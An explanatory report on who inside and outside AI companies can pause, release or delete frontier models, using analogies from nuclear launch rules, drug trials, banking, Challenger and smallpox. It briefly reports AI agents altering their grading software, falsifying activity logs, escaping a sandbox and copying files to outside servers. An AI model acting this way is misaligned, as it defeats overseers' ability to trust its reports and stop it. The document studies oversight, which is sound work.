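The US Air Force requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise if the other does something wrong. To launch a missile, two officers turn separate keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. These precautions make it very hard for one mad, disloyal or mistaken person to do something irreversible.

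Relying on several people to check a decision works less well when they make the same mistake. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Several people had skipped or skimped on checks that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half.

Requiring two keys also does little to ensure that a launch order is wise. The president alone can give the order, and although the two officers can check each other, both are trained to obey it. In 1973 a trainee launch officer, Harold Hering, asked how he could know that such an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force took him off the course.

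The two-person rule exists to prevent an act, so it suits deleting or publishing a model better than pausing one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require two people's approval before a company lets a system act faster than people can respond, because they count that as giving up control permanently. But if the engineer needed a second person's approval to pause the run on Friday night, the model would keep running while he looked for someone to give it.

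### An independent outsider

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. An independent data monitoring board does, and it can recommend ending the trial early. In 1989 one such board found that two drugs meant to steady the heartbeats of heart attack survivors had more than doubled the patients' death rate, and the organisers stopped giving them. The company or agency that pays for a trial usually makes the final decision, but it would find it very hard to explain ignoring the board.

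Boards can stop trials wrongly. If a board checks the results five times, and stops whenever it sees a difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it will stop about 14% of trials of a drug that does nothing. Statisticians therefore set a stricter standard for early checks. Under one common method, a board that plans five checks will stop at the first only for a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 trials. Even so, trials that stop early because a drug seems to work tend to overestimate its benefit. An AI company that runs the same safety test every week has the same problem, since a sound model will eventually fail by chance.

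Bank supervisors have more power than monitoring boards. They can ask questions, then issue warnings, give orders and finally take away a bank's licence. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks did some of this for themselves through their clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as evidence that companies can agree to supervision before any law requires it.

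FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor may understandably hesitate to close a large bank, because closing it can cause the panic that supervision exists to prevent. An outsider at an AI company would face a similar problem if halting a run could ruin the company.

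### A trigger fixed in advance

After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a fixed amount. Under current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index drops 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% the market closes. No one needs the courage to order a halt during a crash, because people set the levels when they were calm. The breakers halted trading four times in March 2020.

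A circuit breaker's threshold can be set too high or too low. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American shares fell by about 9% and recovered within minutes, but the breaker didn't trigger because it was set at 10%. China introduced breakers at 5% and 7% in January 2016. They closed the market twice in the first week, perhaps partly because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities then suspended the breakers.

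Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". Somebody must decide what to measure and check that the measurement is accurate. This is harder with AI than with share prices, because a model may be able to interfere with the measurement. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents altered the software that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A trigger that relied on those logs might never have gone off. The model must therefore be unable to tamper with the system that records its actions, and people still need the power to stop a run that no trigger has caught.

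### Counting votes

Suppose five people see the alarm and judge it independently. Each has a 10% chance of judging a safe run dangerous and a 20% chance of judging a dangerous run safe. The company can let any one of them stop the run, or it can require more than one vote.

If it requires three, a false stop happens when at least three of the five are wrong about a safe run, which has a probability of

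10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

A missed stop happens when at least three of them miss a real danger. The same sum with 0.2 and 0.8 gives a probability of 5.8%. The table shows the result for each rule, and its last column gives the range of losses for which that rule does the least harm on average if one alarm in ten is real.

| Votes required to stop | False stop | Missed stop | Best if a missed stop is this many times as bad as a false one |
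|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% | More than 460 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 13 to 460 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.36 to 13 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% | 0.01 to 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% | Less than 0.01 |

If one of these people decided alone, she would make a false stop 10% of the time and a missed stop 20% of the time. Requiring two or three votes out of five lowers both error rates, as long as five people are awake and can vote quickly.

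How many people should have to agree to a stop depends on what the company is stopping and how. Suppose an overnight pause costs $1 million and a dangerous run could do $1 billion of damage. Failing to stop a dangerous run is then 1,000 times as bad as pausing a safe one, so any one person should be able to pause the run. If the damage would be only $100 million, two people should have to agree. This is a reason not to make stopping too easy for minor faults.

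Deletion is different because replacing the model would cost $400 million. Once the run is paused, voters who decline to delete the model tonight can vote again tomorrow, so a missed deletion adds only the risk of keeping the weights for another day. If that risk is equivalent to losing $40 million, a missed deletion is a tenth as bad as a mistaken one, and the company should require four votes. If it is equivalent to losing $2 million, the company should require all five.

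Open release reverses the arithmetic because publishing is the irreversible step. If all five people must approve before the company publishes the weights, any one of them can block the release. The company will then publish a dangerous model only when all five miss the danger, which happens 0.03% of the time. It will also hold back 41% of safe models, at least until the doubters change their minds.

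Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board to decide reversible matters by simple majority and possibly irreversible ones, including restarting a paused run, by a larger majority. If four of our five people had to approve a restart, they would restart a dangerous run 0.7% of the time and keep a safe one paused 8.1% of the time. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a frontier system that has just broken out of its sandbox.

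### When everyone watches the same screen

These figures rely on people making their mistakes independently, which colleagues who read the same logs rarely do.

Suppose the five judge for themselves half the time, and the other half they all believe the same monitoring software, which is wrong as often as one of them would be. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.03% to 10%. Under majority voting, it rises from 5.8% to about 13%, and the chance of a false stop from 0.9% to 5.4%. The rule that lets anyone stop a run loses by far the most because its strength was that somebody would probably see what the others had missed.

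Sharing information still helps, because people with more facts make fewer mistakes. But suppose a long meeting cut each person's chance of missing a danger from 20% to 10% and left all five with the same opinion. They would then miss 10% of dangers under any voting rule, compared with 5.8% if they had voted by majority without ever meeting. It would be better for each person to write down a verdict before the meeting, and better still if one of them looked at different evidence, such as the contents of the files instead of the monitor's summary. If any one person can pause the run, those who reach a verdict early don't need to wait for the meeting.

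### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, learned that the next morning's launch would be unusually cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would move too slowly in the cold to hold back the hot gas. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F a year earlier, soot had got past a seal. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA that evening that the company advised against launching below 53°F.

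George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not go against it, so Thiokol in effect had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

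Lund explained that NASA had always made Thiokol prove its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he felt that Thiokol had to prove they were not ready, which it couldn't do. He said he didn't notice the change until several days after the meeting, though Boisjoly had felt it at the time.

NASA had some reason to doubt the engineers. A flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials thought the engineers' data "didn't hold together". A fuller comparison would have helped, since all four earlier launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones, but the engineers had only a few hours to prepare. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that proving the seals would fail was impossible anyway,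 because five of them held even on the day of the accident.

Suppose the engineers had put the chance of disaster at 20% the night before the Challenger launch. That risk would have been too high to prove the launch safe and too low to prove it unsafe, so the decision would have depended on which side had to prove its case. Thiokol kept its veto throughout the evening, but couldn't use it once it had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

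The objection also never reached the officials with final authority over the launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall centre, told the Commission he had decided not to pass it on, although his deputy thought he should. According to the Los Angeles Times, Marshall's director said the "reporting chain" had not required him to pass it on either. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials with final authority would have launched if they had known all the facts. Historians have questioned whether poor communication explains as much as the Commission believed, but Lund's account of the burden of proof doesn't depend on how much it explains.

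The head of safety can't prove on Friday night that the files are dangerous. If the chief executive demands proof, she will be overruled, as Boisjoly was, even if her job description says she may stop a run. Her authority therefore needs a standard of evidence. A credible sign of danger should be enough for a pause, and anyone who wants to restart the run should have to show that it is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before a restart, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

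One objection is that nobody may be able to meet such a standard. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that a watertight safety case may be impossible for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Someone who expects great benefits from those models could fairly say this amounts to a ban. Specifying how much proof is enough would help. She cites the American nuclear regulator, which wants reactor designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. But engineers have decades of experience with reactors, and nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier system with much confidence.

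When stopping a system means deleting its weights, the burden of proof should fall on the person who wants to stop it. Anyone who proposes an irreversible act should have to justify it, whether that is launching a shuttle, publishing a model or destroying one.

### The four tests in *Who Can Say No?*

Before the Challenger launch, contractors certified to NASA in writing that their parts were ready, and officials at several levels reviewed the certificates. But the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of this paperwork. An AI company could just as easily write a long safety policy that never leads it to stop a system.

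Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference. They want every company that builds frontier systems to say publicly who inside it can stop one, who outside it can check that decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check. They would accept an answer only if it has four things:

- a named owner, meaning a person whom others can ask afterwards why she decided as she did;
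- a date on which the arrangement took effect, or will;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or else an honest statement that nobody has done either.

The last test is the hardest to pass through good writing alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues say they would rather read that a company has not yet stopped anything than read a description of its process. The company in the invented case would fail unless it admitted that it had never tried. But a company could pass by rehearsing a stop on a small, harmless model, naming an owner and publishing a number, and still be unwilling to halt the run its investors are waiting for. The number of stops is also ambiguous, because frequent stops may mean that people are alert or that they keep letting problems develop.

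For now, *Who Can Say No?* asks companies only to publish these answers, but its larger proposal is a supervisor with the power to stop a system. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor, unlike the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan, has independent pay and the authority to give orders, and they want an AI supervisor to have both. The supervisor could block a company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. All the companies would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor. The person with the power to stop a system would not report to the chief executive. A contract could create this power, though they think the power would need a law to last. Under their proposal, the contract would take effect only once enough companies had signed.

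Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The four list fifty older mechanisms, from the jury to the engineer's stamp, but say that these illustrate the idea and don't show that it would work for AI. They are right to be cautious, because they picked the examples.

### Objections to a supervisor

The most familiar objection is capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the organisation it is supposed to check. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen approved its accounts. The American aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking on its own 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. A common fund would address supervisors' financial dependence on the companies they check, but they would still depend on the industry for expertise, because the people who can understand a frontier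 system have often worked for an AI company or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a supervisor's staff may join a company they have checked, which they accept would reduce the dependence but not end it.

Naming one owner can also produce a scapegoat. If a run goes wrong, the board may find it easier to blame the head of safety than to change anything else. Fear of being blamed can distort her decisions, which Rosenbacke and colleagues compare to a surgeon keeping his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would have reviewers judge the decision by what people knew at the time, and would record who gave a warning and who overruled it. That record would protect her if she had asked for a pause on Friday night and the chief executive had refused. It would protect her less if she had made a reasonable guess that turned out badly, because reviewers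 find it hard to set aside what they know about the outcome.

Delay is a serious problem for any outsider with the power to stop a system. Under the proposal, a concern goes to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. An agent that is copying files to another server could finish before then. The supervisor would therefore be able to stop the system briefly in an emergency, and only the independent body could extend the stop. Practice can shorten the other steps. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

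The objection that this concentrates power is harder to answer. Someone who could halt any frontier system could use that power to favor one company over another, either by choice or under government pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the supervisor with fixed terms, a fast right of appeal and a public record of every override. They would also record decisions not to act, which the Credit Suisse case shows can matter as much. They admit that somebody would then have to oversee the supervisor, and that there is "no last checker". Hastings-Woodhouse would confine her board to questions of technical safety and give it no say in how the government uses AI against its rivals, though she concedes that the two are hard to separate.

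It seems wise to limit the power to stop a system. A supervisor who can only order a pause, which lapses unless other people renew it, has much less power to abuse than one who can order a deletion or a release. However, a company could wait out a short pause if the people who must renew it become afraid to do so.

### The last smallpox virus

Governments have spent about forty years deciding whether to destroy the last known stocks of the smallpox virus, which are dangerous and irreplaceable. In 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people, no longer existed in nature. The stocks are now in two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. Keeping them risks another escape like the one in 1978, when the virus got out of a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked upstairs.

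The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, first discussed destroying the smallpox virus stocks in 1986, according to MyJoyOnline. WHO originally planned to destroy them in 1993, as The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports, but postponed this under pressure from the United States and other rich countries. At a meeting in Geneva, WHO's ten expert advisers unanimously judged that the danger of an accident or attack outweighed the value of the research, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. In 1996 the Assembly resolved that the stocks should be destroyed in 1999. In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep them until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). In 2011 it reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed, but put off choosing a date for another three years.

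Scientists learned more while they waited. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox, in 2018. By then, most of WHO's advisers thought that researchers no longer needed the live virus for new vaccine work but still needed it to develop a second drug. They were divided about whether it was still needed for diagnostic tests. Option value is supposed to work this way, with reviewers checking which uses remain and ruling out some of them.

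The case for destroying the smallpox stocks also weakened because someone might be able to remake the virus. Scientists had published its genetic sequence, and by 2016 a laboratory had built the related horsepox virus from scratch. In 2014, Inger Damon of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and two co-authors had argued that such methods cast doubt on whether anyone could ever fully destroy smallpox, The Scientist reports. Destroying the stocks removes less of the danger if somebody can remake the virus, and the same is true of deleting an AI model when a thief holds a copy or a competitor can train something similar.

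One could call all this a failure of nerve. Global Health Watch's *4.09 Smallpox eradication* describes the resolutions as "repeated (and unimplemented)" and says that Russia and the United States refused to carry them out. This criticism has some force. The Assembly had the authority to decide, but the two governments held the virus, and each extension suited them. The risk from short delays also adds up. If the chance of a disastrous escape were 1 in 1,000 each year (an invented figure), the total chance over the 33 years since 1993 would be about 3%.

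The World Health Assembly postponed the decision on destroying the smallpox virus, but it made the laboratories accept regular inspections, open research and annual reports as conditions of keeping it. The inspections continue. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list a visit to the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and one to Atlanta that ended in May 2026. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, in 2024 the Assembly stopped describing retention as a prelude to destruction and endorsed it for further research, with another review due by 2029. An AI company that kept a dangerous model's weights for study could accept similar terms, with permission that expires on a set date unless renewed.

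WHO has also overseen the destruction of smallpox material when there was less reason to keep it. In June 2014, workers at an American facility found 16 old vials that seemed to contain the virus. Staff moved them securely to one of the two authorised laboratories, where tests found live virus in six. Scientists sequenced those six samples and found that one belonged to a previously unrecorded strain. They destroyed the vials only after that, in front of WHO safety staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses. If a company has to delete a frontier system, it could similarly secure the weights, learn what it safely can from them, and then delete the last copy in front of outside witnesses.

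## How AI companies assign the power to stop

Six large frontier AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft) have published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Most of these rules are fairly clear about who decides whether to release a model. They are vaguer about who can stop one that is still in training, and they barely cover who can delete one. Senior executives usually make the final decision, and none of the six companies has given an outsider the power to halt anything.

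### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High, and must also have safeguards while developing one that reaches Critical.

At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

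The advisory group has a formal right to advise but no authority to stop a run. The leadership appoints its members and chair to one-year terms and can make decisions without it. In the framework's words, the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". One advantage is that a chief executive who doesn't have to wait for a committee can also stop a run sooner. Other employees have less formal power. They can report a suspected breach of the rules and ask for a summary of the test results, but the framework gives them no right to halt a run.

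The group has still grown in importance. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI put all its safety governance under the group in an earlier reorganisation, with Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, as chair. Rotating the chair brings in fresh views, as OpenAI intended, but a chair who depends on the company's leaders for reappointment may hesitate to oppose them.

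The framework's rule for Critical models comes closest to an automatic stop. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. People have much more control over this halt than over a stock exchange's circuit breaker. Someone must first judge that the model has reached the threshold, and the framework calls for a holistic judgement rather than a single score. OpenAI can then end the halt by writing the missing standard itself, without outside approval.

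This weakness became important in 2026, when OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, complained that the company had still not updated the framework and was improvising Astra's safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, promised that researchers' work would wait until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The promise is firm about timing, but OpenAI still decides what the requirements are.

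The framework also has an exception for competition. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are better than simply citing competition as a reason, because outsiders can at least see that OpenAI has used the exception. But if several companies had the same exception, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

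A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and is meant to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework refers to the older one for deployment decisions. It mostly concerns externally deployed models, and it omits the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. The company's clearest promise to stop is therefore missing from the document that the state can most easily enforce.

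### The committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and the nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety.

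The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Safety and Security Committee much more power than the Preparedness Framework describes:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but not serve on it.
- It can order safeguards, or halt the release of a model, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release.
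- A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission and ignore the financial interests of shareholders.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same conditions. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. She therefore represents an unusually large number of people, but she doesn't have much power over a training run. OpenAI must warn her before significant changes to its governance, and California before material changes to the committee's authority. Its senior managers must also be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report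 a particular dangerous run to them.

The committee's clearest power is over releases, which would not help much in the invented case because nobody is planning a release that Friday night. Its approval right may extend beyond releases, because its remit includes how the company develops models. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained what counts as a safety and security decision, and asks the company to publish the contract. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the committee could order a pause in training.

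People have also disagreed about whether the nonprofit's control is real. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). There is now some evidence, because Kolter has testified in court that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance.

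However, the committee may not learn enough about the company's work to know what to block. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but had not yet done so. Not For Private Gain is critical of OpenAI, and the committee may have unannounced help. Still, a few part-time directors would struggle to follow thousands of research jobs, even with excellent judgement and full legal powers.

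In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit names both the nonprofit and the company and asks for injunctions, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta had to ask a judge because his agreement with OpenAI did not let him stop a run himself. No court has yet ruled on the suit.

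### Who looks at the whole risk

The advisory group and the committee both rely on other people to find the danger. For several years, a preparedness team at OpenAI did much of that work, assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

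OpenAI denied disbanding the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that both sides agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. They disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team.

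Whether somebody still considers the risks together matters more than the label. If a model is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at hiding its reasoning, the specialist in each area might not be alarmed, but the two skills together are much more dangerous than either alone. Jain could take this wider view if she has the time and the staff. Specialists in research teams may notice problems sooner than a separate team would, though they will feel more pressure from their colleagues' deadlines.

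### Safety cases and the first half hour

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, including for restarting a paused run. By November 2026, it required an approved one for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to run the model, just as the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch would have wanted it on those who wanted to launch.

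The value of a safety case depends on who approves it. A researcher who wants to start a run can write a persuasive argument for it, and a colleague with the same deadline may not look hard for flaws. A safety case can also go out of date. In the invented example, the company might have had an excellent safety case that relied on the sandbox. That argument would have failed once the model reached an outside server, and the run should have lost its approval until someone wrote a new safety case.

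OpenAI says that when it decides to halt a research job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. In a September letter to members of Congress, the company partly explained who makes that decision. As Goryachev (2026) describes the letter in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, automated alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who had 30 minutes to check whether an alert was genuine. OpenAI said it eventually wanted severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

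A swarm of agents can do far more in half an hour than a person can. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions in about two and a half days. At that average rate, they would take about 140 actions in 30 minutes and about three in 35 seconds. The 30 minutes is a limit on checking. A clear case could take much less time, but an unclear one could take longer to stop if the engineers then had to find somebody with the authority to act.

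The company could instead pause first and check afterwards. If most alerts were false, stopping an expensive run for each one would be too disruptive, so it makes sense to match the response to the alert, as OpenAI plans. Pausing at once seems justified when an agent uses a stray password to leave its sandbox, but perhaps not when it only tries to open a file it isn't allowed to read.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

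Anthropic gives the job to a named official, the responsible scaling officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role in 2024. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, he and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also received any reports that the company was breaking the policy, and had to tell the board about serious ones.

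One officer is easier to hold to account than a committee whose chair changes. If a release needs approval from both Kaplan and the chief executive, either can block it, which is sensible for a step nobody can take back. But Kaplan helps lead the research he has to judge, and the chief executive is responsible for the business, so neither is independent in the way a drug trial's monitoring board is.

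The two men's judgement has mattered more since Version 3.0 of the policy removed the pledge to pause, because the earlier policy specified when they had to stop.

Anthropic supplements a normal board with an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority. The company must also notify the trustees of certain major actions. The trust is meant to provide directors who don't owe their seats to investors.

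The trust chooses some of the directors who could order a pause, and it can replace them if they choose badly, but it can't order a pause itself. This power may have a large effect over several years, because a chief executive will hesitate to ignore a board that he can't control. It would have almost no effect on a Friday night, because the files would be long gone by the time the trustees had learned about the run, persuaded the directors to act, and perhaps replaced some of them.

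A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic reasonably included this provision because it regarded the trust as an experiment that might go wrong. But it leaves the trust most vulnerable when investors object to it, and they would object most if the trust had just stopped a profitable model.

OpenAI's committee has a more direct power, since it can halt a release by itself. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards. A company could have both advantages if an independent trust appointed a committee that could order a pause without first replacing anyone.

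### Evaluators inside the company

When Anthropic committed to giving evaluators employee-level access, the first step of Amodei's plan, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models while they train. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether anyone would notice.

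This is an improvement on testing a finished model from outside. The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and they will publish reports. Apollo has also negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals limit its conclusions.

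But the assessors get less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that their access is narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge. He hopes it is a first step towards keeping that pledge.

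Suppose the engineer in the invented case tells Apollo that he warned his managers about stray passwords and they ignored him. Under the rule about conversations, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

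The reported terms cover access and publication, but they don't let an assessor halt a run. An assessor who sees something frightening can tell OpenAI and later tell the public. That may persuade the company to stop, as a monitoring board's advice usually persuades the sponsor of a drug trial. But the sponsor gets that advice while the trial is still running, whereas a report that comes out after four months may describe a run that ended long before.

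### Four other companies

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on safety cases. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company's safety and compliance councils review the case before general release and before some large internal uses. Google aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unresolved risk to public safety. Councils are less likely than one person to act on a whim, but it is hard to know whom to contact in an emergency.

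Microsoft's framework of February 2025 is clearer about which individuals decide. Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment after reading a written recommendation. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

Meta's framework, from the same month, provides for stopping development when a model poses a critical risk that the company can't reduce. It leaves the decision to senior leaders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors who overruled him could soon lose their seats.

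xAI's risk framework of August 2025 assigns particular risks to "risk owners" among its staff. The company would temporarily shut a system down if leaving it on would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, and would contact law enforcement about an imminent threat. This is one of the few explicit references to switching off a running system, but the framework doesn't settle which person gives the order.

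All four documents predate the incidents of summer 2026, and the companies' practice may have become stricter since. The table compares the rules of all six but leaves out powers that governments have whether or not a company agrees.

| Company | Who may pause | Who may release | Who may overrule them | Who outside is told | Can an outsider halt anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or his delegate | The same, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Two attorneys general, about changes in governance; four assessors, within agreed limits | No |
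| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The same | The board, some of whose members the trust elects | The public, through risk reports; evaluators, once they are in place | No |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | The same | Not specified | Governments, in serious cases | No |
| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | The same | Not specified | The public, through information on each model's capabilities | No |
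| Meta | Senior leaders | The same | Not specified | No particular body | No |
| xAI | No one person specified | Not specified | Not specified | Law enforcement, if a threat is imminent | No |

Where the rules don't specify who can overrule the executives, a board can normally do so under company law. The first column shows the larger gap. In most of these companies, the person who may pause a run also wants it finished, and the rules don't give an engineer like the one in the invented case the right to stop it first and explain afterwards. Individual teams may well allow this informally, but an engineer who isn't sure he has permission is likely to wait for an order.

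### Who may delete a model

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of every later model that it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise rules out most deletions but allows termination, because Anthropic may still withdraw a model from customers.

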